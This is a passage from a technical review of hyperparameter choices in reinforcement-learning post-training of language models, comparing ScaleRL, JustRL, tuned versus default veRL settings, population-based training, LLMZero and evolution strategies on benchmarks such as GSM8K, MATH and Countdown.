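Most components hardly changed the asymptote when Khatri and colleagues replaced them. The researchers still argue against settling for the default versions, because a component that looks redundant on one model can be decisive on another. Their best example is the FP32 final layer, which made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the full recipe but improved results on Scout.

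The second example is the loss function, since DAPO's needs the right clipping bound and CISPO's does not. The right bound for a new model isn't known in advance, so a loss that works without it is useful even if it doesn't improve results on the first model.

This strongly supports choosing components that tolerate imprecise settings. It gives weaker support for ScaleRL as a whole, because only the FP32 layer has a leave-one-out test on a second model. The batch-wide scaling of advantages, for example, might help, hurt or make no difference on other models.

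JustRL reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that techniques should be left out until a simple recipe fails. The two positions suit different compute budgets. If a run takes two weeks on 32 GPUs, starting again after a failure is practical. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it makes more sense to include a safeguard that may prove unnecessary, provided that it does no harm. Even a well-established addition can do harm, as JustRL found with the length penalty.

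### Independent tests in 2026

Later studies have tested ScaleRL's curve more directly than its recipe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the curve to results from Qwen3-14B, trained on mathematics alone and on mathematics with code. The curve matched the observed scores well, but so did a straight line in the logarithm of compute. For the mathematics-only run tested on MATH500, the curve explained 98.2% of the variation and the line 97.5%. The curve's fitted asymptote for that run was 1.0, a perfect score, which makes it no help in comparing the ceilings of two settings.

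*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with much smaller models. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models had enough information to determine the curve. For the rest, the study used a line in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the reward. Both results suggest that researchers can measure an asymptote only in runs long enough to begin levelling off, which limits how many groups can use Khatri and colleagues' method to choose settings.

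Other researchers keep one configuration across many models to make comparisons fair. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose its settings once, on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code, and used them unchanged on other model families and on search tasks. According to the paper, retuning for each experiment would have mixed the effect of the data with that of the hyperparameters. But fixed settings can also mix the two. If a learning rate suits the 8-billion-parameter model better than another family, that family will appear to benefit less from additional data.

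Values close to JustRL's have also been used for other tasks. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to call software tools, using a learning rate of 1e-6, batches of 256 prompts split into mini-batches of 64, and 8 rollouts per prompt. It added a KL penalty of 0.001 and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a fifteenth of JustRL's limit. The length limit had to change because a tool call is much shorter than a competition proof, but the learning rate, batch size and number of rollouts per prompt stayed the same.

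## Library defaults compared with tuned settings

Measuring how far copied settings fall short requires training the same model on the same task twice, once with those settings and once with settings found by a search. Chen and colleagues did this for three models and four tasks: GSM8K, MATH, and two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MMLU (57 academic subjects).

Their copied settings, called the "VeRL Recipe", are a constant learning rate of 1e-6, a clipping range of 0.2, a gradient cap of 1.0, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and 3 rollouts per prompt. They compared this recipe with three searches over the same settings: random search, BOHB and their own method. Random search picks combinations without using earlier results, while BOHB, an established method, learns from earlier trials and stops weak ones early. Each search had 48 hours per model and task. The table gives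 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Settings from | GSM8K | MATH | OpenBookQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | recipe | 67.32 | 22.99 | 83.00 | 61.22 | 58.63 |
| | random search | 78.39 | 30.97 | 85.60 | 64.23 | 64.80 |
| | BOHB | 86.66 | 48.62 | 85.80 | 66.08 | 71.79 |
| | their search | 87.11 | 48.64 | 87.80 | 68.34 | 72.97 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | recipe | 83.47 | 63.21 | 88.20 | 68.81 | 75.92 |
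| | random search | 84.99 | 66.93 | 89.40 | 68.98 | 77.58 |
| | BOHB | 81.65 | 70.29 | 91.00 | 69.58 | 78.13 |
| | their search | 88.17 | 68.19 | 91.00 | 71.23 | 79.65 |
| Qwen-3 14B | recipe | 93.03 | 70.21 | 90.60 | 70.92 | 81.19 |
| | their search | 94.84 | 71.83 | 92.60 | 72.14 | 82.85 |

The average gain over the recipe was 14.3 points for the Llama model, 3.7 for Qwen-2.5 and 1.7 for Qwen-3. The headline claim of gains from 5.8% to 111.6% matches only the four Llama results. These percentages are relative, so the Llama model's rise from 22.99 to 48.64 on MATH counts as 111.6%. The relative gains were 3.2% to 7.9% for Qwen-2.5 and 1.7% to 2.3% for Qwen-3. The two mathematics tasks account for about four fifths of the Llama model's total gain.

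On Llama, BOHB came within 1.2 points of the new search method on average, so most of the gain did not depend on that method. But on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 scored almost two points lower with BOHB's settings than with the recipe the search was meant to improve on. Including that recipe among the trials would be a simple safeguard against this.

### How the search works

Chen and colleagues save time by running most trials on a proxy, a small model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the same family as the target. The search repeats these steps:

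1. It chooses a combination of settings φ and a number of training steps r.
2. It trains the proxy with them, and stops early if the run looks bad.
3. It saves a checkpoint and scores the proxy.
4. It adds the result to a statistical model, which predicts the score of combinations that it has not tried.

The method is a form of Bayesian optimization. The statistical model, a Gaussian process, gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for each combination, and the search picks the trial with the highest value of

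$$\alpha(\phi,r)=\frac{\text{expected gain over the best score so far}}{\text{expected training time}}$$

Suppose one trial is expected to add 1 point in two hours, and another 0.4 points in half an hour. The search runs the shorter trial first because its expected gain is 0.8 points per hour, compared with 0.5 for the longer one.

A trial stops early if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step, the training reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the reward stays at zero. The KL rule may be too strict early in a run. Growth of 15% per step doubles the divergence in five steps, which could be normal when the divergence starts from zero.

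The search starts with short runs of many combinations of settings and continues only the promising ones from their checkpoints. The large model then trains for three passes over the data with the best settings found.

For Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K, a proxy trial took 0.59 hours on average, compared with 2.2 hours for a BOHB trial and 8.8 hours for a full random-search trial. In 48 hours, that allows about 80 trials instead of 22 or 5. Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time, with these results:

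| Version of the search | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.17% |
| Trials on the large model instead of the proxy | 86.88% |
| No early stopping | 86.35% |
| No reuse of checkpoints | 84.84% |

The proxy's contribution of 1.3 points is hard to distinguish from noise. The choice of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, and any variation between training runs would add to that.

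### Whether the proxy picks the right settings

Chen and colleagues tested whether hyperparameter settings rank in the same order on a small model as on a large one. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K with the same five random combinations of settings. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

With five items, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the two orders differ by one swap between neighbours. Five of the 120 possible orders agree at least that well, so a proxy with no predictive value would do so about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of agreement, but it comes from one model pair and one task. Random combinations can also include plainly bad ones, which are easy to rank, while a search mainly needs to separate the best few. If the swap was between first and second place, the proxy ranked the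 wrong combination first despite the high correlation.

The known failures involve learning rates above 5e-6, which sometimes looked good on the proxy but seemed to make the larger model overfit, as the learning-rate section described. A sensible precaution would be to test the proxy's best three or four combinations of settings on the large model before choosing one.

Transfer across model sizes is also unsettled outside reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls reliable transfer from small proxies to large models a critical open question. It describes one partial solution, maximal update parametrization, which sets up a model so that training stays stable as its layers get wider. Chen and colleagues instead rely on the proxy and target coming from the same family, and they say their approach is untested when the proxy is dense and the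 target is a mixture-of-experts model.

### Larger gains on harder problems

MATH has five difficulty levels. The table compares the recipe with the searched settings on Qwen-2.5 7B. The last column gives the share of the recipe's wrong answers that the searched settings eliminated.

| Level | Recipe | Searched | Gain in points | Relative gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 91.08% | 91.30% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% |
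| 2 | 79.98% | 83.56% | 3.6 | 4.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 72.50% | 77.28% | 4.8 | 6.6% | 17% |
| 4 | 58.98% | 65.98% | 7.0 | 11.9% | 17% |
| 5 (hardest) | 38.80% | 46.07% | 7.3 | 18.7% | 12% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters affect performance more on difficult problems. The gains in points support this up to level 4, but the relative gains exaggerate it because the baseline score is lower at each successive level. Tuning removed an equal share of errors at levels 2 to 4 and a somewhat smaller share at level 5. Easy problems may leave less room for improvement.

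The same two models were also tested on two competitions that were not part of the training. On AMC 2023, the model trained with the searched settings solved 37 of 83 problems, and the model trained with the recipe solved 23. On AIME 2025, the first solved one of 30 and the second solved none, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

### How far to trust the comparison

Chen and colleagues do not say which questions they used to score the trials. They describe training and test sets but no validation set, so the search may have chosen its settings using the test questions. The resulting bias is probably modest for their own method, because its trials ran on the small model and a lucky result there would inflate the large model's score only if both models were lucky on the same questions. Random search and BOHB chose between runs of the large model itself, so their scores could be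 more inflated.

They report no repeated seeds either, and they call the four Qwen-2.5 gains statistically significant without naming a test. On OpenBookQA, the gain of 2.8 points is 14 of 500 questions, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points if the two scores are independent. The Llama model's average gain of 14 points is far larger than any such noise. Qwen-3's gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the differences between identical runs in other studies.

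More seriously, the Llama model trained with the recipe scored well below Meta's published figures for the starting model. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 84.5% on GSM8K and 51.9% on MATH for the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that Chen and colleagues started from. After training with the recipe, their model scored 67.3% and 23.0%. With the searched settings, it scored 87.1% and 48.6%, slightly above Meta's figure on GSM8K and below it on MATH.

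Either the recipe damaged the model, or the two evaluations differ. Meta's GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples, and a strict answer checker can mark a correct solution wrong because of its format. If format explains the gap, much of the apparent benefit of tuning may come from the model learning the answer format the checker required. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, which would have settled the question. Until someone measures those models with the same prompts and checker, the rise from 58.63 to 72.97 is weak evidence of how much worse the model reasons when trained with default settings.

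The runs were also short. Three passes over GSM8K's 7,470 training problems in batches of 256 take about 88 steps, whereas the JustRL runs lasted thousands, so the search may have favoured settings that produce fast early gains. The winning run may also have generated more data, because the search fixed the number of passes but allowed up to 5 rollouts per prompt, and going from 3 rollouts to 5 produces 67% more responses. The paper doesn't list the winning settings, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from generating more responses.

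Three rollouts is also an unusually small group. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a GRPO setup in the same library with the same learning rate and clipping range, but with 8 rollouts, no KL penalty and 500 steps. If the model solves a problem one time in four, 44% of groups of 3 give no training signal, compared with 10% of groups of 8. A recipe with 8 rollouts would therefore probably have been harder to beat.

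### What poor settings can lose

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on logic puzzles, ran each configuration with eight seeds, and kept validation and test puzzles separate. They had tuned one configuration by hand over successive trial runs, and then chose a second to resemble a plausible guess made before any tuning.

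| Setting | Tuned by hand | Plausible guess |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 1e-4 |
| Prompts × rollouts | 40 × 8 | 48 × 4 |
| Mini-batch size | 64 | 24 |
| Passes over each batch | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Clipping range (GSPO), below and above 1 | 0.0003 and 0.0004 | 0.002 and 0.002 |
| Average test accuracy | 75.40% | 40.87% |

The guessed settings lost 34.5 points. None of the values is absurd, but they all push towards larger or more frequent updates. They allow up to 32 updates per batch, compared with 10 in the tuned version, and double the learning rate. Training improved at first, then deteriorated and did not recover, so these settings might have looked acceptable in a short trial. Because Xu and colleagues chose the values to be suboptimal, the loss shows how much a bad choice can matter but is weak evidence about the average library default.

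Xu and colleagues' own method adjusts settings during training. It trains eight models side by side and compares them on validation problems at equal running time. If a model in the bottom quarter is moderately behind the leader, the method changes some of its settings at random. If the model is far behind, it copies the weights and about half the settings of a stronger model, then changes some of them. They also tested a version that copies but never changes a setting.

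| Method | From tuned settings | From the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, independent runs | 75.40% | 40.87% |
| Copying stronger models only | 77.73% | 70.07% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.59% | 76.40% |

Copying better runs over failing ones, without changing the poor settings, recovered 29 of the 35.5 points that the full method gained from the poor start. Changing the settings added another 6 points there, but nothing measurable from the tuned start.

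Xu and colleagues also tested whether the method had only found a better fixed configuration. On Nemotron, a mixture of science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, they took the typical final value of each setting across the eight models and trained eight new models with those values from the beginning. The new models did better than the hand-tuned ones but worse than the models whose settings had changed during training. The hand-tuned values were therefore not optimal on that task, and values that work well at the end of a run may not work well throughout. On the puzzles, for example, the learning rate tended to rise early and fall later, while the number of rollouts per prompt grew.

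Another test reused the 4-billion-parameter model's hand-tuned Nemotron settings on a 9-billion-parameter model. Eight runs with these fixed settings averaged 55.0% (standard deviation 3.4 points), while eight models trained with the adaptive method averaged 63.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points). Some of the nine-point gap must again come from copying, so it is an upper estimate of the loss from reusing the settings.

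### One recipe on four subjects

In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the task. As a baseline, they took a GRPO recipe that practitioners at Amazon had developed for Qwen3 on other tasks, such as mathematics, and applied it unchanged to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry, biomedical questions, music theory and general science. Each task had 500 validation and 500 test questions.

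They compared it with eight random combinations and with LLMZero, a system in which a language model reads the training curves and proposes new settings for the next stage of training. LLMZero can go back to an earlier checkpoint and try a different continuation. They also applied the four-stage schedule that LLMZero had found for music theory, unchanged, to the other subjects. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

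| Task | Untrained | Fixed recipe | Random search | LLMZero | Schedule from music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 82.2 | – |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 |

The same recipe doubled the chemistry score and produced no gain in general science. It beat random search on biomedical questions but scored 16 points below LLMZero in music theory. Its performance on one subject was a poor predictor of its performance on another, even with the same model and number of training problems.

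Part of the difference comes from the amount of training. The recipe made one pass over the 5,000 training problems, while the random combinations made three or five. Someone who copied the recipe would still have got the lower scores, but the number of passes could be the setting that mattered most. An experiment within LLMZero suggests that changing settings during a run also helps. When Fang and colleagues restricted LLMZero to one fixed configuration per run, its music score fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. These are single runs, and with 500 questions the standard error is about two points.

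The borrowed schedule matched LLMZero on chemistry and general science but did worse than the plain recipe on biomedical questions. Copying a tuned schedule can therefore be as risky as copying a default. Fang and colleagues note that all four tasks had equally large training sets, which made their schedule easier to transfer. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the recipe failed before the first step because the GPUs ran out of memory.

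### How earlier training changes the best settings

Models also differ in how much they have already learned about a task. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* with 1,370 configurations of ten settings. They trained Llama-3.1 8B to operate web pages, starting GRPO from three points: the original instruction-tuned model, and the same model after a smaller or a larger amount of supervised training to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model's successful attempts.

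Repeating every configuration with several seeds would have taken too much compute, so they used the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling existing results. To judge a setting such as temperature, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw runs at random from the whole collection, with replacement. Give less weight to runs whose temperature many other runs share, so that each temperature has an equal chance.
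2. Find the best run in the sample and credit its temperature with a win.
3. Record the best score for every temperature in the sample.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of wins estimates the probability that a temperature belongs to the best configuration.

The method compares each value of a setting using the other settings that work best with it, whereas a sweep of one setting at a time keeps the others fixed.

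The procedure's weakness is that it counts only the best run in each sample. If all temperatures have the same number of runs, any particular run appears in about 63% of samples. The best run overall wins every sample that contains it, so one lucky run is enough to give its temperature a win rate of about 63%. The procedure also cannot show what an untested combination would have scored, as Vattikonda and colleagues acknowledge.

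The best choice changed with the starting point for most settings:

| Setting | Original model | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring tasks of medium difficulty | helps | harms |
| Showing the agent its error messages | helps | does not help |
| Advantage | raw rewards work better | comparison within the group works better |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | helps | helps less |
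| Probability ratio and clipping | harm | can stabilize training |
| Discount rate | above 0.9 | about 0.5 after much supervised training |

(The discount rate determines how much a reward counts for actions taken several steps before it. At 0.5, each additional step halves its weight.)

Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that clipping slows down a weak model that still has much to learn, but protects a stronger one from destructive updates. They also found that supervised training sharply reduced the model's entropy at first, and suspect that this explains many of the differences.

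A temperature of 0.25 consistently gave the best results, a batch of 512 was robust in all experiments, and a learning rate of 1e-6 generally worked better than the alternative. (The paper calls 1e-6 the larger value, although its list of tested rates also includes 5e-6.) Leaving out groups with identical rewards helped in most cases. The learning rate matches the library defaults, but the temperature is a quarter of their usual 1.0. A web agent may need less randomness than a model solving mathematics problems because a single random mistake in a sequence of clicks and keystrokes can ruin an attempt.

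Two smaller sweeps fit this pattern. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tuned one coefficient of a new training method separately for each type of model. The best value was 1.0 for base models, 0.5 for instruction-tuned models and 0.2 for models that had already learned to reason at length. The method beat GRPO at every value tested, so a poorly chosen coefficient reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict its own behaviour. The results were fairly stable when the number of passes or rollouts changed, but more sensitive to the learning rate and reward design.

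For their main comparison, Vattikonda and colleagues pooled all the runs and chose one compromise configuration to use from every starting point. On the small web tasks of MiniWoB++, agents that switched early from supervised training to GRPO with these settings needed about 6 exaFLOPs to match the best purely supervised agent, which needed 11. One configuration was therefore adequate for several stages of the same model's training, although it was not the best for each. The result averages the top two of ten trials, so a single attempt would probably do less well. For Qwen2.5 7B, they replaced GRPO with training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, because that was more stable.

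## Evolution strategies with one setting for seven models

Qiu and colleagues avoid most of GRPO's settings by using evolution strategies (ES) instead. These methods, which date from the 1960s and 1970s, make random changes to a model and update it based on how well each change works. The researchers trained seven models on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the KL experiments, using the same three hyperparameter values for all of them. Each model scored higher with ES than with PPO or GRPO.

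### How the update works

In each iteration, ES makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight in each copy. Each copy answers the training problems, always choosing the most probable token, and earns an average reward. ES then moves the original weights θ towards the copies that scored above average and away from the others:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

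Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise and σ is the noise scale. $R_i$ is the copy's reward and α is the learning rate. $Z_i$ has the same form as GRPO's advantage, but it compares whole models instead of responses to one prompt.

Here is the calculation for one weight of 0.0200, with three copies and σ = 0.001:

| Copy | Noise ε | Perturbed weight | Reward | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
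| 1 | +1.2 | 0.0212 | 0.34 | +1.22 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.0196 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.0192 | 0.26 | −1.22 |

The average of Z × ε is 0.82. With α = 0.0005, the weight rises by 0.0004 to 0.0204.

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, a noise scale of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Earlier ES work used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. ES has no clipping range, KL penalty, entropy bonus or sampling temperature, though users still choose the response limit, the number of training problems and the number of iterations. It computes no gradients, which saves a good deal of GPU memory.

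### The Countdown results

Each ES run generated 3 million responses over 500 iterations on 200 training problems, and the reinforcement-learning runs generated the same number. The table gives percent accuracy on 2,000 test problems. The PPO and GRPO columns without a library name come from two small open-source programs, with a separate hyperparameter search for each model. The February 2026 revision of the paper adds the veRL columns, which use that library's usual values for mathematics.

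| Model | Untrained | ES | veRL Dr. GRPO | veRL GRPO | GRPO, n = 30 | GRPO, n = 8 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 43.8 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
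| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 50.2 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 49.9 | 42.8 |
| Average gain | – | 36.4 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 17.9 |

ES gained 36.4 points on average, compared with about 21 for the searched GRPO runs, and reached 60.5% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. Its average lead over the veRL runs is smaller, at 7.3 points. On the smallest model, its lead falls from 13.9 points over GRPO to 0.9 points over Dr. GRPO, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 1.1 points).

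### How strong the baselines were

The search for each model covered only the four combinations of KL coefficient and learning rate described in the section on the KL penalty. It did not include a learning rate of 3e-6, which is between the two rates tested and worked well in several experiments in the learning-rate section.

The search also did not make up for a weak implementation. On six of the seven models, veRL's GRPO, run without a hyperparameter search, beat both GRPO runs that had one. It reached 13.0% on the smallest model, where those two runs had learned almost nothing, so their failure came from the implementation or its settings, not from GRPO itself. A search over veRL's settings might have narrowed the gap to ES further.

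The small training set may also have hurt the baselines. Three million responses to 200 problems is 15,000 per problem, enough for a model to overfit.

A replication from Berkeley supports these doubts. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same three ES values and compared them with veRL's GRPO, with 30 rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They trained two of the seven models on Countdown:

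| Model | Study | ES | Best GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two ES scores nearly agree, but the replication's GRPO score is more than twice the original one. Abdi and colleagues report each run's peak accuracy on validation data, which raises both methods' scores somewhat but cannot explain the 22-point gap in GRPO scores.

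They also trained both models on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench. Across all four tasks, GRPO beat ES in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 to 4 points. They kept each method's settings fixed throughout, so on these models and tasks, the fixed GRPO configuration transferred at least as well as the fixed ES one.

Abdi and colleagues probably got a higher ES score on the Qwen model because they formatted the prompts with Qwen's own chat template and used FP16 instead of BF16. The number format could matter because Qiu and colleagues' program adds each copy's contribution to the weights separately. A typical contribution is 0.0005 / 30, or about 0.00002, which is roughly a third of the smallest step that would change a BF16 weight near 0.02. FP16 is eight times finer at that size, so it would preserve many contributions that BF16 rounds away.

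Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got the opposite result on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They swept settings for both methods and trained on 200 examples per task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
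| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

After 300 iterations, ES led on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The noise scale of 0.0015 and learning rate of 0.00075 came from a sweep, and both were 50% higher than the values Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown.

### Variation between runs

Qiu and colleagues also used ES in their short-answer experiment with Qwen-2.5 7B, with four seeds per setting. The length-based reward ranges from 0 (2,000 characters off the shortest correct answer) to 1 (an exact match in length). They trained on only two questions and evaluated on eight others, such as the capital of France. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for the settings that averaged above 0.85.

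| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES | σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES | σ = 0.0015, α = 0.00075 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

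The paper concludes that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times that of ES, but this compares the most variable GRPO setting with the steadier of the two ES settings. Comparing the least variable GRPO setting (0.038) with the other ES setting (0.008) gives a ratio of about 5, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. ES also never produced the meaningless symbols that GRPO sometimes produced at low β.

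ES may be steadier because it adds randomness once per copy of the model, whereas GRPO adds it at every token. ES also maximizes the average reward of many slightly different models, so a trick that works only at one exact set of weights earns little reward.

However, the experiment doesn't support a single best ES setting. The larger noise scale gave a higher reward but tripled the KL divergence, and a third value, 0.0005, missed the 0.85 cutoff.

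The steadiness of ES may not extend to other measures either. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in sequence and measured how far each stage shifted the model's outputs on the other tasks, relative to the shift on the task being trained. Over three seeds, this ratio was 0.53 ± 0.41 for ES and 0.23 ± 0.11 for GRPO.

### Mathematics and longer reasoning

Countdown needs only a short search through a few numbers, so success on it is weak evidence about performance on solutions thousands of tokens long. Qiu and colleagues' own mathematics experiment used a limit of 3,000 tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH problems and compared three ES checkpoints with published reinforcement-learning models. Averaged over five tests, the ES checkpoints scored 45.6% to 48.3%, up from 26.5% before training. The published models scored 40.8% to 49.6%.

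The ES checkpoints were chosen partly by their scores on these same tests, so the ES figures are somewhat inflated. The best checkpoint also came from a run that departed slightly from the fixed setting, with the learning rate halved for the last ten updates.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). To match the computation, they gave ES 32 copies of the model and GRPO 8 rollouts per prompt, since GRPO also computes gradients. They trained three models on GSM8K and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on DeepScaleR's harder problems. The averages cover six tasks for the first three models and four mathematics tests for the DeepSeek model.

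| Model | One answer: untrained | GRPO | ES | Best of 32: untrained | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO did better than ES for every model when the model gave one answer, but ES did better when at least one of 32 answers had to be right. Ba and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's loss of entropy, which ES largely avoided. They say that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a follow-up from Qiu's laboratory, reports the same advantage for ES when a model has many attempts.

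The DeepSeek run is the closest of these tests to the long-reasoning experiments in earlier sections, because JustRL and DeepScaleR started from the same model. ES left the model's AIME 2024 score roughly unchanged (23.4% before training, 22.8% after), while GRPO raised it to 27.6%. The run made only one pass over the data, and a longer one might give a different result, but this one doesn't suggest that ES's advantage on Countdown carries over to long solutions.

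### How sensitive the method is

Qiu and colleagues found that one ES configuration was adequate for seven models on Countdown. Because they tested no other ES configuration, the experiment can't show that ES is much less sensitive to hyperparameters than reinforcement learning, as they claim.

A later study from the same laboratory, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), did vary the noise scale when training Qwen-2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles. The model improved much less with noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 than with 0.001, and training broke down when the noise was too large.

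Their explanation starts from a surprising observation. For much of a successful run, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the update still improved it, because some copies were less bad than others. If the noise is too small, the copies' scores differ mostly through chance. If it is too large, the scores no longer reflect which direction is better near the original weights. In a simplified model, the best noise scale is

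$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $\sigma_\xi$ is the random variation in a copy's measured reward, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)$ measures how sharply the reward curves as the weights change.

The fourth root may help explain why one value worked on several models. Quadrupling the random variation only doubles the best noise scale, and a 16-fold increase in $\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)$ only halves it. But the same mathematical model implies that, when chance and curvature account for most of the spread in scores, a noise scale wrong by a factor of two still loses about 30% of the expected progress per step, and one wrong by a factor of four loses about 65%. The 65% loss fits the poor result at 0.00025 if 0.001 was close to the best value.

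Ba and colleagues tested the population size. The table gives the smoothed GSM8K training reward after 300 updates.

| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

A population of about 30 copies was adequate for all three models, and half that was nearly enough for the two larger ones. With 8 copies, the smallest model's reward fell during training. Dailey and colleagues likewise found that the gain per update on Sudoku levelled off near 30 copies.

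Suitable settings depend on the reward as well as the model. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the necessary population depends on how often copies earn different rewards, so a pass-or-fail reward needs more copies than a finely graded one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) changed its ES variant's settings when moving from Countdown to GSM8K. It raised the population from 512 to about 8,000 and the noise scale from 0.0007 to 0.002, and lowered the learning rate after a new search.

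### When to stop

The number of iterations may be the hardest ES setting to copy, because the weights keep drifting after the score stops improving. Most of each update is random movement that has little effect on the task. Hoy and colleagues show that the total distance moved closely follows a random walk:

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d\,T}{N}}$$

where d is the number of weights and T is the number of iterations. For their 4-billion-parameter model, this gives about 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 to 1.8.

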